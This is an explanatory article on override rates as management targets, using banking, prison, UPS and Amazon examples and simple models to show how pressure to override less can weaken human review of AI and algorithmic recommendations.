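# Override rates as management targets and their effect on human oversight of AI

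## What is an override rate, and what can it show?

An override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that human reviewers replace with a decision of their own. Banks, insurers, hospitals and prison services use software to propose a decision in each case, which a person then accepts or changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The override rate is easy to compute because the software usually logs acceptances and overrides. Managers often take a low rate as a sign that the automation works and a high one as a sign that the reviewers are slow or stubborn. Some organizations also set an override target, which is a maximum, minimum or range for the rate, and judge staff or managers by it.

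An override rate is the share of a model's reviewed recommendations that human reviewers reject. For example, a bank's scoring model gives a credit card applicant 676 points and recommends refusal because the cut-off is 680. An underwriter reviews the file, finds a pay rise that the model had no data on, and approves the card. The underwriter is the reviewer, and the approval is an override. At the end of the month, the manager's dashboard shows that the team reviewed 1,000 recommendations and overrode 40, an override rate of 4%. The other 96% is the agreement rate.

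The manager wants to know whether the reviewers catch the model's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by a similar result, which is how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To find out, the manager needs to know whether each recommendation was right, which the dashboard doesn't show. The manager could then divide the 40 overrides into correct overrides (the recommendation was wrong) and wrong overrides (it was right), and the 960 acceptances into sound ones and missed errors, which are wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepted.

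### Three unknowns in one number

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that reviewers override, and f the share of right ones that they override. Out of N recommendations, eN are wrong, and reviewers override ehN of them. The other (1−e)N are right, and reviewers override (1−e)fN of those. Add the two and divide by N, and the override rate O is:

O = e·h + (1−e)·f

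The first term is the correct overrides and the second is the wrong ones. The formula has no separate term for missed errors, which make up a share e·(1−h) of all cases.

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 (e = 4%) | 200 (e = 20%) |
| Correct overrides | 36 (h = 90%) | 32 (h = 16%) |
| Wrong overrides | 4 (f = 0.4%) | 8 (f = 1%) |
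| **Override rate** | **4%** | **4%** |
| Missed errors | 4 | 168 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 176 |

Both managers see an override rate of 4%. Team A's reviewers reduced the number of wrong decisions by 80%, from 40 to 8. Team B's reduced it by only 12%, from 200 to 176, and approved 168 wrong recommendations. Checking the overrides would not reveal Team B's problem either, because 32 of its 40 were correct, compared with 36 of 40 for Team A. Almost all of the difference between the teams is in the cases that nobody overrode.

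A manager with an independent estimate of e can use the override rate to set an upper limit on h. Correct overrides cannot outnumber all overrides, so h can be no larger than O/e. If an audit finds that 20% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 4% of all recommendations, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. But a high override rate does not prove that h is high, since reviewers may have overridden correct recommendations.

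Psychologists have a standard tool for this kind of problem, signal detection theory, which describes how well a person picks out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, has the matching formulas for someone who checks AI-assisted text. The hit rate there is the share of errors that the checker corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements that the checker changes. Those are h and f, and they combine into two quantities:

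d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before overriding. Team A has a d′ of about 3.9 and a c of about 0.7, while Team B has a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 1.7. Team B's reviewers are therefore worse at spotting errors and more reluctant to override, the opposite of what one would want from people who face five times as many errors. Either problem could lower an override rate, and the two need different remedies.

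A fair score depends on both h and f, because a reviewer can get a perfect h by overriding everything or a perfect f by overriding nothing.

h and f are much harder to measure than O because someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong, and in many jobs the answer comes late or never. When an underwriter approves a card against the model's advice, the bank eventually learns whether the customer pays or defaults, but a refused applicant leaves no repayment record. In its manual for bank examiners, the FDIC (2024), the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes "reject inferencing", in which people who build scoring models make assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved. If the model and the underwriter both turn down a creditworthy person, the underwriter has missed an error that may never come to light.

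### What counts as an override, and out of how many

Even a basic count of overrides depends on choices that dashboards rarely show. Banks and prisons counted overrides of simple scoring systems long before today's AI, so some of the clearest definitions come from them.

The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), in a chapter that dates from 2007, gives three override rates. The overall rate divides all overrides by all applicants. The high-side rate divides refusals above the cut-off score by the number of applicants above it, and the low-side rate divides approvals below the cut-off by the number of applicants below it. If 700 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and underwriters refuse 10 of them, while approving 30 of the 300 below, the overall rate is 4%, the high-side rate 1.4% and the low-side rate 10%. A bank worried about bad loans would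 look at the low-side rate, and an applicant with a good score would care about the high-side rate.

Researchers sometimes narrow the denominator further. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, and both cover only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's. A reviewer who would have reached the same answer alone has not deferred to the AI, but an ordinary agreement rate counts that case the same as one in which the reviewer switched to the AI's answer.

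When an AI agent carries out many steps on its own, it is unclear whether to calculate the override rate per prompt or per task. If a user approves 49 steps of a task and blocks the fiftieth, the rate is 2% per prompt and 100% per task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users end up approving one prompt after another to keep the agent going, which leads to "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

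The numerator can vary just as much, depending on what counts as an override. The 2011 guidance on model risk that the FDIC and other US regulators applied to banks counted a model's output as overridden when users ignored, altered or reversed it. Many dashboards would count only reversals. An underwriter who accepts an approval but halves the credit limit has altered the output, but that change may not be counted.

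The distinction between discretionary and mandatory overrides has the largest effect on the override rate. A reviewer makes a discretionary override on their own judgment, and a mandatory one because a policy requires it, whatever they think. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency that advises prisons, made this distinction in a 2003 brief on the scoring systems that set a prisoner's security level. An agency may, for example, bar certain prisoners from minimum-security sites regardless of their score. The brief gives 5 to 15 percent as a normal range for discretionary overrides. The FDIC uses similar categories for lending. A policy override follows a special rule for a type of application, an informational override relies on facts outside the score, like the pay rise above, and an intuitional override relies on judgment.

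Mixing these kinds of override can make a rate nearly impossible to interpret. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covers 58,524 risk assessments of people on probation or supervised release in the United States. Officers overrode 9.4% of them. Policy overrides, which apply to listed groups such as sex offenders, accounted for 6.5 percentage points of that rate, and discretionary overrides for only 2.9.

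Officers had logged 3,121 overrides as discretionary, about 5.3% of all cases. When the researchers used text mining to sort the written reasons, they found that 45% of these overrides had been mislabeled and were made for policy reasons. As a measure of officers' independent judgment, the original count was therefore nearly double the corrected figure.

A mandatory override can also be wrong, and the error then comes from the rule rather than from a reviewer's judgment. In New Mexico, policy sent some prisoners who had scored for Level II facilities to Level III. The *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Departments Prison Population* reports that they had misconduct rates there similar to those of prisoners who had stayed at Level II, so the state was supervising them more closely than it needed to.

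Firms track several relatives of the override rate, often on the same screen:

- **Agreement rate:** one minus the override rate; also adherence, concurrence or acceptance.
- **Touchless or straight-through processing rate:** the share of cases that the system completes with no human involvement.
- **Chatbot containment rate:** the share of customer conversations that end without a transfer to a person.

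Letting some cases skip human review can change the override rate. If Team A's bank lets the team's 500 easiest cases through without review, and none of the team's 40 overrides came from those cases, the team's rate doubles from 4% to 8% even though every reviewer decides as before.

### When the rate is a reason to look

A sudden change in the override rate, or a gap between similar teams, is worth investigating as long as nobody is judged by the rate. Once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop measuring well, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

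The override rate is least useful as an alarm when reviewers are weakest, which is when the organization needs one most. If h and f stay constant while the AI gets worse, the formula implies that O rises by h − f for each unit of increase in e. Suppose a model update adds four errors per hundred cases. Team A's rate rises from 4% to 7.6%, which a manager would probably notice. Team B's rises from 4% to only 4.6%, and with 1,000 cases a month, chance alone moves a 4% rate by about 0.6 points in a typical month.

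A fall in the override rate is harder to interpret than a rise. If Team A's rate drops from 4% to 2.2%, the model may have halved its errors, leaving about 2 uncaught per 1,000 cases. Or the reviewers may be catching half as many errors as before, leaving 22 uncaught. The dashboard shows the same figure either way, and a manager who hopes the automation is improving will find the first explanation easy to believe.

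US bank regulators have interpreted high override rates differently. The FDIC's credit card manual treats a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off score, which suggests a problem with the staff making them. Under the 2011 guidance, a high rate was often a sign that the model needed revision. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process*, frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own credit policy. Each diagnosis can hold in a given bank, because O rises with both f and e. A high rate can also be harmless, since the FDIC expects that rates may climb for a while after a bank changes systems, until staff trust the new one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. Its passage on monitoring does not cover overrides, and generative and agentic AI are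 outside its scope.

Very low numbers deserve as much scrutiny as high ones. The FDIC's list of warning signs for examiners includes both high or rising volumes of exceptions, which are loans that a bank approved against its own lending policy, and "extremely low or non-existent exception volumes". A lack of exceptions may mean that the policy is too vague for any loan to violate it.

Teams' override rates are comparable only when their caseloads are similar. In the federal supervision data, officers overrode 77% of the assessments of people convicted of sex offenses and 5% of those in drug cases. Even if officers in two offices behaved identically, an office with one sex offense case for every nine drug cases would have an override rate of about 12%, and an office with only drug cases would have a rate of 5%. When the cases are alike, a gap can be serious. The San Francisco Fed warns that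 a lender who overrides scores inconsistently may be treating similar applicants unequally on grounds that the law prohibits.

None of these signals shows its own cause, so someone has to read the case files. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends pairing correction rates with qualitative case reviews, because a high rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. The review has to include accepted cases. A manager who checked 40 randomly chosen acceptances from each team would expect to find about seven wrong ones in Team B's sample and most likely none in Team A's.

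## How does an override rate become a management target?

Software can produce an override rate with almost no work, whereas reading case files takes an expert's time. At the delivery company UPS, and twice at Amazon, managers moved from counting overrides to discouraging them by similar steps. Each time, the company expected large savings from a new system, on the assumption that staff would follow its recommendations. The software logged what staff did when they didn't follow them. Managers took frequent overrides as a sign of habit or inefficiency and made overriding harder, for example by demanding a reason or a superior's approval. The last step is to restrict overrides in the software, which planners at Amazon set as a goal for 2026.

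### Savings that assume compliance

UPS's routing software, ORION, gives each of the company's 55,000 US drivers an order for the day's stops. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of building and deploying ORION at more than $295 million and the expected savings at $300 million to $400 million a year, or roughly $5,500 to $7,300 per driver. The savings disappear if drivers ignore the routes, so a manager who has promised those savings has a reason to count every time a driver departs from the route.

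Drivers had been changing their routes for decades. Before ORION, each driver roughly followed a standard "base route" that engineers left in place for two years or more, and UPS taught drivers to use their judgment in adjusting it to the day's packages. ORION took over those adjustments. Holland and colleagues, who all worked for UPS, report that on average it makes them better than drivers do. Once UPS required drivers to follow the new routes, changing the order of stops became a departure from the plan rather than a skill the company taught.

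In *Meet ORION* (2014), Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the drivers' union, told members that UPS wanted them on "85 percent trace", meaning they should follow the prescribed order at least 85% of the time. Managers called in drivers who fell below that figure or drove more miles than ORION had projected. This account comes from a critic of UPS and dates from early in the rollout, when about 7,000 drivers used the system.

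Drivers could still break trace when they had to, but TDU advised those whose instructions made no sense to raise the problem with a supervisor, then work as directed and write that down. Drivers who took this advice would sometimes follow a route they believed was wrong, and their trace figures would look good.

### Amazon's "hands off the wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's stock to buy, at what price and for which warehouse. In 2012 the company's leaders began to ask whether software could do this instead. A team under Ralf Herbrich, then Amazon's director of machine learning, started with textbook methods, which worked for perhaps 1,000 products out of 20 million and failed on those that sold only occasionally. After the team had spent several years improving the forecasts, Amazon added them to the vendor managers' software as advice. TheWrap's *How Amazon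 Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes this history.

At first, Amazon's managers could easily override the algorithm's forecasts. If a brand told them about a coming marketing campaign, they could order more stock to meet demand that was not in the forecast. Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), which draws on people familiar with the program, reports that overriding became harder as the forecasts proved accurate. Managers had to justify each override, and the company's push to automate made them reluctant to try.

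In 2015 the program became "Hands off the Wheel", and senior executives soon set high goals for the percentage of retail employees' actions that should be entirely hands-off. These goals were in effect override targets, because each manual change lowered the percentage. A manager who checked an order and left it unchanged would presumably have scored the same as one who never checked it. Some manual changes also needed approval from a category manager, an executive who ran a whole product line.

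Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, thought the software's authority was justified. "The numbers don't lie," she told Bloomberg. "It's a better model." Other staff were glad to hand over tedious work such as inventory spreadsheets. Kwon's opinion carries some weight because the program reduced her own discretion. She also told Kantrowitz that management was taking away buyers' freedom to decide what to order for big holidays.

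A model that beats buyers on average can still be wrong about a toy whose maker has just booked a television campaign. The rule Bloomberg describes required buyers to justify any override, whether they had information like that or only a hunch. A good reason is easier to write down than a hunch, so this requirement can discourage weak overrides more than strong ones. But the reluctance Bloomberg's sources describe came from the general push to automate as well as the paperwork, and having a good reason doesn't protect a buyer from that push.

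Executives also had reason to distrust the overrides, since vendor managers had a stake in being needed. At a meeting about the program's goals, one employee asked whether staff should look for other roles, as they were "working ourselves out of a job". The presenter eventually agreed that the program would reduce human involvement. Amazon (2020) said the purpose was to automate tasks so that people could move to building new products, and denied that it was to eliminate jobs. Whether or not the program aimed to cut jobs, an executive could not easily tell if a buyer had overridden a forecast because of expertise or to protect their own position.

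### Amazon's warehouse staffing software

Amazon later also tried to automate moment-to-moment decisions about where warehouse employees should work. Business Insider reported in July 2026, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that some warehouse managers kept overriding or bypassing the software. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an account of that report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, names three systems. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving people between areas, and Right Link Station records when support staff sign in. Amazon planned to extend the systems to dozens of sites in North America.

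The load-balancing tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes, and the documents projected that it could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called those figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

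Managers gave several reasons for resisting:

- The software overreacted to brief dips in package volume and recommended cutting staff.
- It moved people away from urgent work, and it stopped managers from reassigning idle employees.
- While the different systems synchronized, some employees could not take on new tasks.
- In one building, according to its manager, the automated moves left packages circulating instead of going through the first time.

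Another manager asked whether the software took into account that a tall, heavy employee was better at one physical task than a small 67-year-old colleague. Some of these complaints are about faults that engineers could fix, but others involve facts the software may never have had.

Some managers wanted to do more than override single recommendations. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked on Slack for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager replied that the team would turn it off temporarily.

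Some sites worked around the software. Amazon's documents acknowledged that they assigned too many people, "hid" hours by editing time records by hand, and exploited loopholes in the system. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes the loopholes as ways to add staff hours. A log of overrides would miss hours hidden in the time records, so managers may have departed from the software's recommendations more often than the recorded rate shows.

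Amazon's planners treated the resistance as a problem with the managers. According to IT之家, they argued in the documents that good recommendations were necessary but not sufficient, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless limits were enforced. They took the bypassing as proof that advice alone does not change behavior, rather than as evidence against the automation.

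The savings forecast encourages that reading. If managers overrode a fifth of the load-balancing recommendations, a planner who spread the projected $193 million evenly over all the recommendations would record a loss of about $39 million. The planner would be assuming that every override was a mistake. But if the software had wrongly predicted a quiet afternoon from a short lull, a manager who overrode it and kept the staff in place would have saved money.

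The planners' remedy was to track manual changes more closely and then limit them. Their measures of success for 2026 included fewer manual interventions in staffing, and their roadmap would restrict how far managers could depart from a recommendation. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

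Amazon replied that the premise of the story was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software only gave them better information. According to the company, the quotations came from an early planning document, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. It also said the Slack channel had only a few managers in it and was meant to collect constructive criticism.

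Much of this reply is compatible with the documents. Managers can have the final say during a pilot even if planners intend to take it away later, and Amazon may have dropped or softened the plan since. The evidence also doesn't show who was right about the staffing, because it consists of managers' anecdotes and planners' projections.

### Does anyone have to follow an algorithm to measure it?

One of the Amazon documents also justified enforcement on the grounds that nobody could truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without it. The argument is partly right. Suppose the software recommends 20 people for a packing area, the manager keeps 24, and the area finishes on time. Because the manager overrode the recommendation, nobody learns whether 20 would have been enough.

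Leaving the overridden cases out of the calculation does not solve this, because managers choose which recommendations to override. In the earlier example, Team A's model was right in 96% of all cases and 99.6% of accepted cases, while Team B's was right in 80% and 82.5%. The better the reviewers are at catching errors, the more the accuracy rate among accepted cases overstates the model's overall accuracy.

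In 2007, the FDIC warned that a high volume of credit-scoring overrides jeopardizes a bank's ability to measure whether its scoring system works.

The problem is more serious when the override rate is higher. If a company knows the outcome of every accepted recommendation, the range of possible values for the model's accuracy is at most as wide as the share of recommendations that reviewers overrode. For Team A, 956 of 1,000 recommendations were right and accepted, and 40 have unknown outcomes, so the model's accuracy must lie between 95.6% and 99.6%. A manager could accept that range. If reviewers had overridden 40% of recommendations, the range would be 40 percentage points wide and nearly useless.

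Enforcement would close the gap, but it would also remove the reviewers' corrections. If Team A's bank made its reviewers accept everything, it would learn that the model was exactly 96% accurate but make 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 instead of 8. Team B's bank would make 200 instead of 176. Enforcement therefore adds the most wrong decisions where reviewers are doing their job well. Each bank would also have measured only the model on its own, when it needs to know whether the model does better with a reviewer or without one.

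Some algorithms can be tested without anyone following their recommendations. Herbrich's team at Amazon tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those the human buyers had achieved. This works for demand forecasts because customers mostly want the same number of winter coats whatever the buyer ordered, although the records omit sales lost when a product sold out. A staffing recommendation is harder to test on old data, because the records show only how 24 people coped with the afternoon's packages, and someone has to estimate how 20 would have done. The planners' argument is therefore stronger for the warehouse software than it would have been for "hands off the wheel".

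In lending, the same argument can even favor allowing overrides. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so if underwriters enforced every refusal the model recommended, the lender couldn't learn which of those applicants would have repaid. Overrides give only a partial picture, because underwriters approve the applicants who look most promising to them.

A company can run a limited trial when only real use can settle the question. UPS's first version of ORION did well in laboratory tests, so a team drove its routes in a car and simulated the deliveries. After several months, they concluded that drivers could not use it. The routes changed too much from day to day, ignored how workers had loaded the van and relied on inaccurate maps. UPS halted testing and gave the team 12 months to show that the project could work, or it would be closed. The team then built the base route into the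 algorithm, and in 2008 UPS tried a prototype on every route at one small center in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. Results there improved only after the team corrected the data and trained the staff.

If UPS had ordered drivers across the country to follow the first version, the algorithm's mistakes would have harmed customers while the company measured its accuracy. The need to measure an algorithm can justify enforcing its recommendations for a limited time at a few sites, which is close to what Amazon says it is doing. Once the trial is over, the company has its measurement and can no longer use that need to justify enforcement.

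### The forms a target takes

The most direct form is a **maximum** share of recommendations that staff may override. Amazon's goal for hands-off actions set a minimum share of decisions to leave untouched, which implies a maximum share that could be changed. The warehouse planners' aim of fewer manual interventions was looser but in one respect harsher, because it had no level that counted as low enough, so a fall to zero would be a success.

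A **permitted deviation** limits how far people may depart from a recommendation. Amazon's roadmap included one for staffing, and one US health insurer's subsidiary reportedly held staff to within 1% of the length of stay its algorithm predicted. A permitted deviation and a maximum override rate can reward opposite behavior. Suppose one warehouse manager follows nine staffing recommendations exactly and adds 15 people on the tenth, while another adds one person every time. The first has an override rate of 10% and the second 100%, although the second added fewer people in total. The second manager would exceed a maximum override rate of 20% but stay within a permitted deviation of two people, while the first would do the opposite.

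UPS's 85% target limited how often drivers could depart from the route. Holland and colleagues report that a typical driver makes 140 to 160 stops a day. If the company counted by stop, a driver with 150 stops could make about 22 of them out of order before falling below the target. A closed road or a bulky load blocking the van could use up much of that allowance, and the percentage would not show whether a driver departed from the route for those reasons or out of stubbornness.

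A **required approval** doesn't need a numerical target. Amazon's category managers had to sign off on some changes to orders, and in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supervisors have to approve some overrides of a child-welfare screening tool. A second opinion can stop a bad override, but it takes up a superior's time, and a superior who has a goal of limiting human changes has a reason to refuse.

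The least visible form is an **unstated limit**. A lender once asked the trade site BankersOnline whether examiners would look for possible discrimination at any bank that overrode more than 10% of its credit scores. The site replied that this was more or less right. The "word on the street" was that examiners used a 10% guideline, at least at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. But the guideline was not in the written examination procedures and could change quickly. In its passage on overrides, the FDIC gives no figure but asks for "considerable caution" from banks whose scoring systems predict losses well and reflect the risks that management is willing to take.

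A rumored limit can constrain lenders more tightly than a written one. A bank that does not know the exact limit has a reason to stay well below 10%, and it cannot ask for an exception to a rule that does not officially exist. Nobody has to justify applying the same 10% to banks with excellent scoring models and banks with poor ones.

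## Why does the rate lose its meaning once people are judged by it?

A bank that keeps its overrides well below a rumored 10% limit will have a low override rate whether or not its scoring model is good. Before the rumor, the rate depended mainly on the model and on what underwriters found in the files, but now it also depends on the limit. Well-known accounts of this problem by an economist, a psychologist and an anthropologist make slightly different claims.

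### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy as a way to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

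Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between two quantities. Suppose a manager has noticed for years that teams with better AI models have lower override rates. If the manager then pushes the rate down, hoping to get the benefits of a better model, the old relationship will tend to fail even if nobody cheats.

In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, argued more broadly that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart. One of Campbell's examples was the share of crimes that a police department solves. Some departments didn't record complaints until they had solved them, which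 corrupted the number. A burglar could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, which corrupted the justice system. If an override rate becomes a target, Campbell's law predicts that the logs will become unreliable and the reviewing will get worse.

The wording that many people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the growth of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn about a particular student from the grade. Goodhart said that such patterns "tend to" collapse, and Campbell described a problem that grows with use, but Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions.

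### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pursuing a goal through a measurable stand-in destroys the relationship between the two. These often occur together. Here the goal is an accurate AI with reviewers who catch its remaining errors, and the stand-in is a low override rate.

The **regressional** form comes from noise. A manager who rewards the best scores also rewards whatever else produced them, including luck. Suppose 100 teams have equally good models and equally good reviewers, and each has a long-run override rate of 4% on 1,000 cases a month. By chance alone, the lowest rate in any month will be around 2.5%, and that team will most likely be back near 4% the next month. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since a statistician can allow for luck by adjusting extreme scores toward the average.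 Inattention is harder to allow for, because a team that has stopped reading the files will have one of the lowest rates every month, and a year of data will make its record look more reliable.

In the **extremal** form, people push the measure outside the range where anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly override 1% of right ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the override rate is 8.9%, and if it is wrong in 4%, the rate is about 4.2%. In that range, a lower rate goes with a better AI. But even a perfect AI would have an override rate of 1%, because reviewers would still override some right recommendations. If the rate settles at 0.5%, the reviewers must be behaving differently, and the manager can no longer work out the AI's error rate from it. The old relationship would give an error rate below zero.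 Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

The **causal** form comes from mistaking an effect for a cause. An accurate AI leads to few overrides, but ordering staff to override less does not make the AI accurate, just as raising students' grades does not teach them anything. If Team A from the earlier example had to halve its rate to 2%, its AI would still make 40 errors per 1,000 cases. Even if the reviewers first gave up all their wrong overrides, they would have to accept 16 more of those errors.

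The **adversarial** form involves people who have goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. An override target gives reviewers a similar reason to get around it. A reviewer could accept a recommendation and then change the result at a later step that the dashboard doesn't count, much as some Amazon warehouses "hid" hours in their time records.

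Regressional, extremal and causal effects need no dishonesty, so a company can't prevent them by hiring trustworthy people or policing its logs.

### Why careful checking loses out

A reviewer's job has several parts, and a dashboard usually measures only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs of this kind to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

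In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, giving t₁ to the unmeasured task and t₂ to the measured one. The burden on the worker is C(t₁ + t₂), so an hour is equally tiring on either task. Pay is αx + β, where x measures only the measured task, α is the reward per unit of x, and β is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people are willing to do some work without a bonus.

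If α is zero, the worker puts in that amount of work and is happy to divide it as the employer asks. If α is positive, only time spent on the measured task earns extra money, so the worker moves all their attention to that task. When the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured task, the employer therefore does best with a fixed wage (α = 0).

Reviewers are measured on speed and agreement but not on careful checking. Someone who studies a file for 20 minutes and then accepts the recommendation leaves the same record as someone who accepts it in 20 seconds, except that the careful reviewer looks slow. A bonus for speed or agreement therefore draws effort away from checking. Rewarding agreement also departs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a worker has to work for the bonus. A reviewer can earn one by working less, since accepting a recommendation usually takes less work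 than overriding it.

The model exaggerates how completely people respond. It assumes the worker doesn't care how the hours are divided, but a nurse who reviews treatment requests may keep checking for the patients' sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, in which the best reward depends on how the two tasks interact. The reward should be smaller if time spent on one task makes the other harder, and can be larger if it makes the other easier. A reviewer who learns to search case files efficiently might become both faster and more careful, and rewarding speed would then do less damage.

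Other writers describe a similar shift in practice. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), human approval of every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) reports that academics adapt their research topics to what they think journals want and optimize their teaching indicators, some simply to survive in a demanding system.

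### When does a reviewer stop overriding?

A reviewer who does check a file still has to decide whether to override. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Compared with accepting, a correct override brings the reviewer a gain B, and a wrong one brings a loss C. Both depend largely on law and workplace custom. Let k be the burden of any override, right or wrong, such as a form to fill in, a superior to persuade or a mark against the team's target.

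An override therefore gains B with probability p, loses C with probability 1 − p, and always costs k. It is worthwhile for the reviewer if

p·B − (1 − p)·C − k > 0

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (C + k) / (B + C)

If B and C are both 1, the threshold is 0.5 when k is 0, so the reviewer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Raising k to 0.6 raises the threshold to 0.8. At k = 1 the threshold is 1, and the reviewer stops overriding because an override is not worthwhile even when the AI is certain to be wrong. For any values of B and C, overriding stops once k is as large as B.

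Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations and thinks 100 of them are probably wrong. The reviewer puts the chance of an error at 55% for 20 of these, 70% for another 20, and 90% for the remaining 60. If these estimates are accurate, the expected results are as follows.

| Cost of any override (k) | Threshold for p | Overrides | Correct | Wrong | Extra wrong decisions compared with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
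| 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58 |

Mild pressure removes the most doubtful overrides first. Raising k from 0 to 0.2 eliminates 20 overrides and adds only two wrong decisions. It could reduce errors if the reviewer is overconfident. If the real chance of error in those 20 cases were 40%, rather than the 55% the reviewer estimated, eliminating the overrides would prevent 12 wrong ones and lose only eight correct ones. Strong pressure removes sound overrides too. Raising k from 0.6 to 1 eliminates the last 60, of which 54 were correct, and adds 48 wrong decisions.

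As k rises from 0 to 0.6, the share of overrides that are correct goes from 79% to 90%, but the number of wrong decisions also increases. A manager who checks only the overrides could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the reviewers are using their discretion better.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a similar penalty, which a decision-maker feels for departing from a recommendation whether or not the decision turns out to be wrong. The penalty can differ between "risky" and "safe" recommendations. A loan officer, for example, might find it harder to approve an applicant the software rejects than to refuse one it approves. The officer would then need stronger reasons for the first kind of override than for the second, and a single override rate would not show this difference.

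A monthly maximum can also make k change from day to day. If a team may override 40 recommendations a month, k is low when it has used ten by the middle of the month, but high when it has used all 40 by the 28th, because one more would put it over the limit. Two applicants with identical files could then get different decisions because of the date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding carry no career penalty under a throughput metric, which would remove a large part of k.

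### From 8% to 4%

Imagine a company tells a team to cut its override rate from 8% to 4%. The team handles 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 50 are wrong. Its reviewers catch 40 of those and mistakenly override 40 correct ones. The table shows three ways the team could reach the target.

| | Starting point | Better AI | Mostly fewer wrong overrides | Mostly fewer correct overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
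| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct overrides | 40 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong overrides | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| **Override rate** | **8%** | **4%** | **4%** | **4%** |
| Missed errors | 10 | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 50 | 25 | 20 | 80 |

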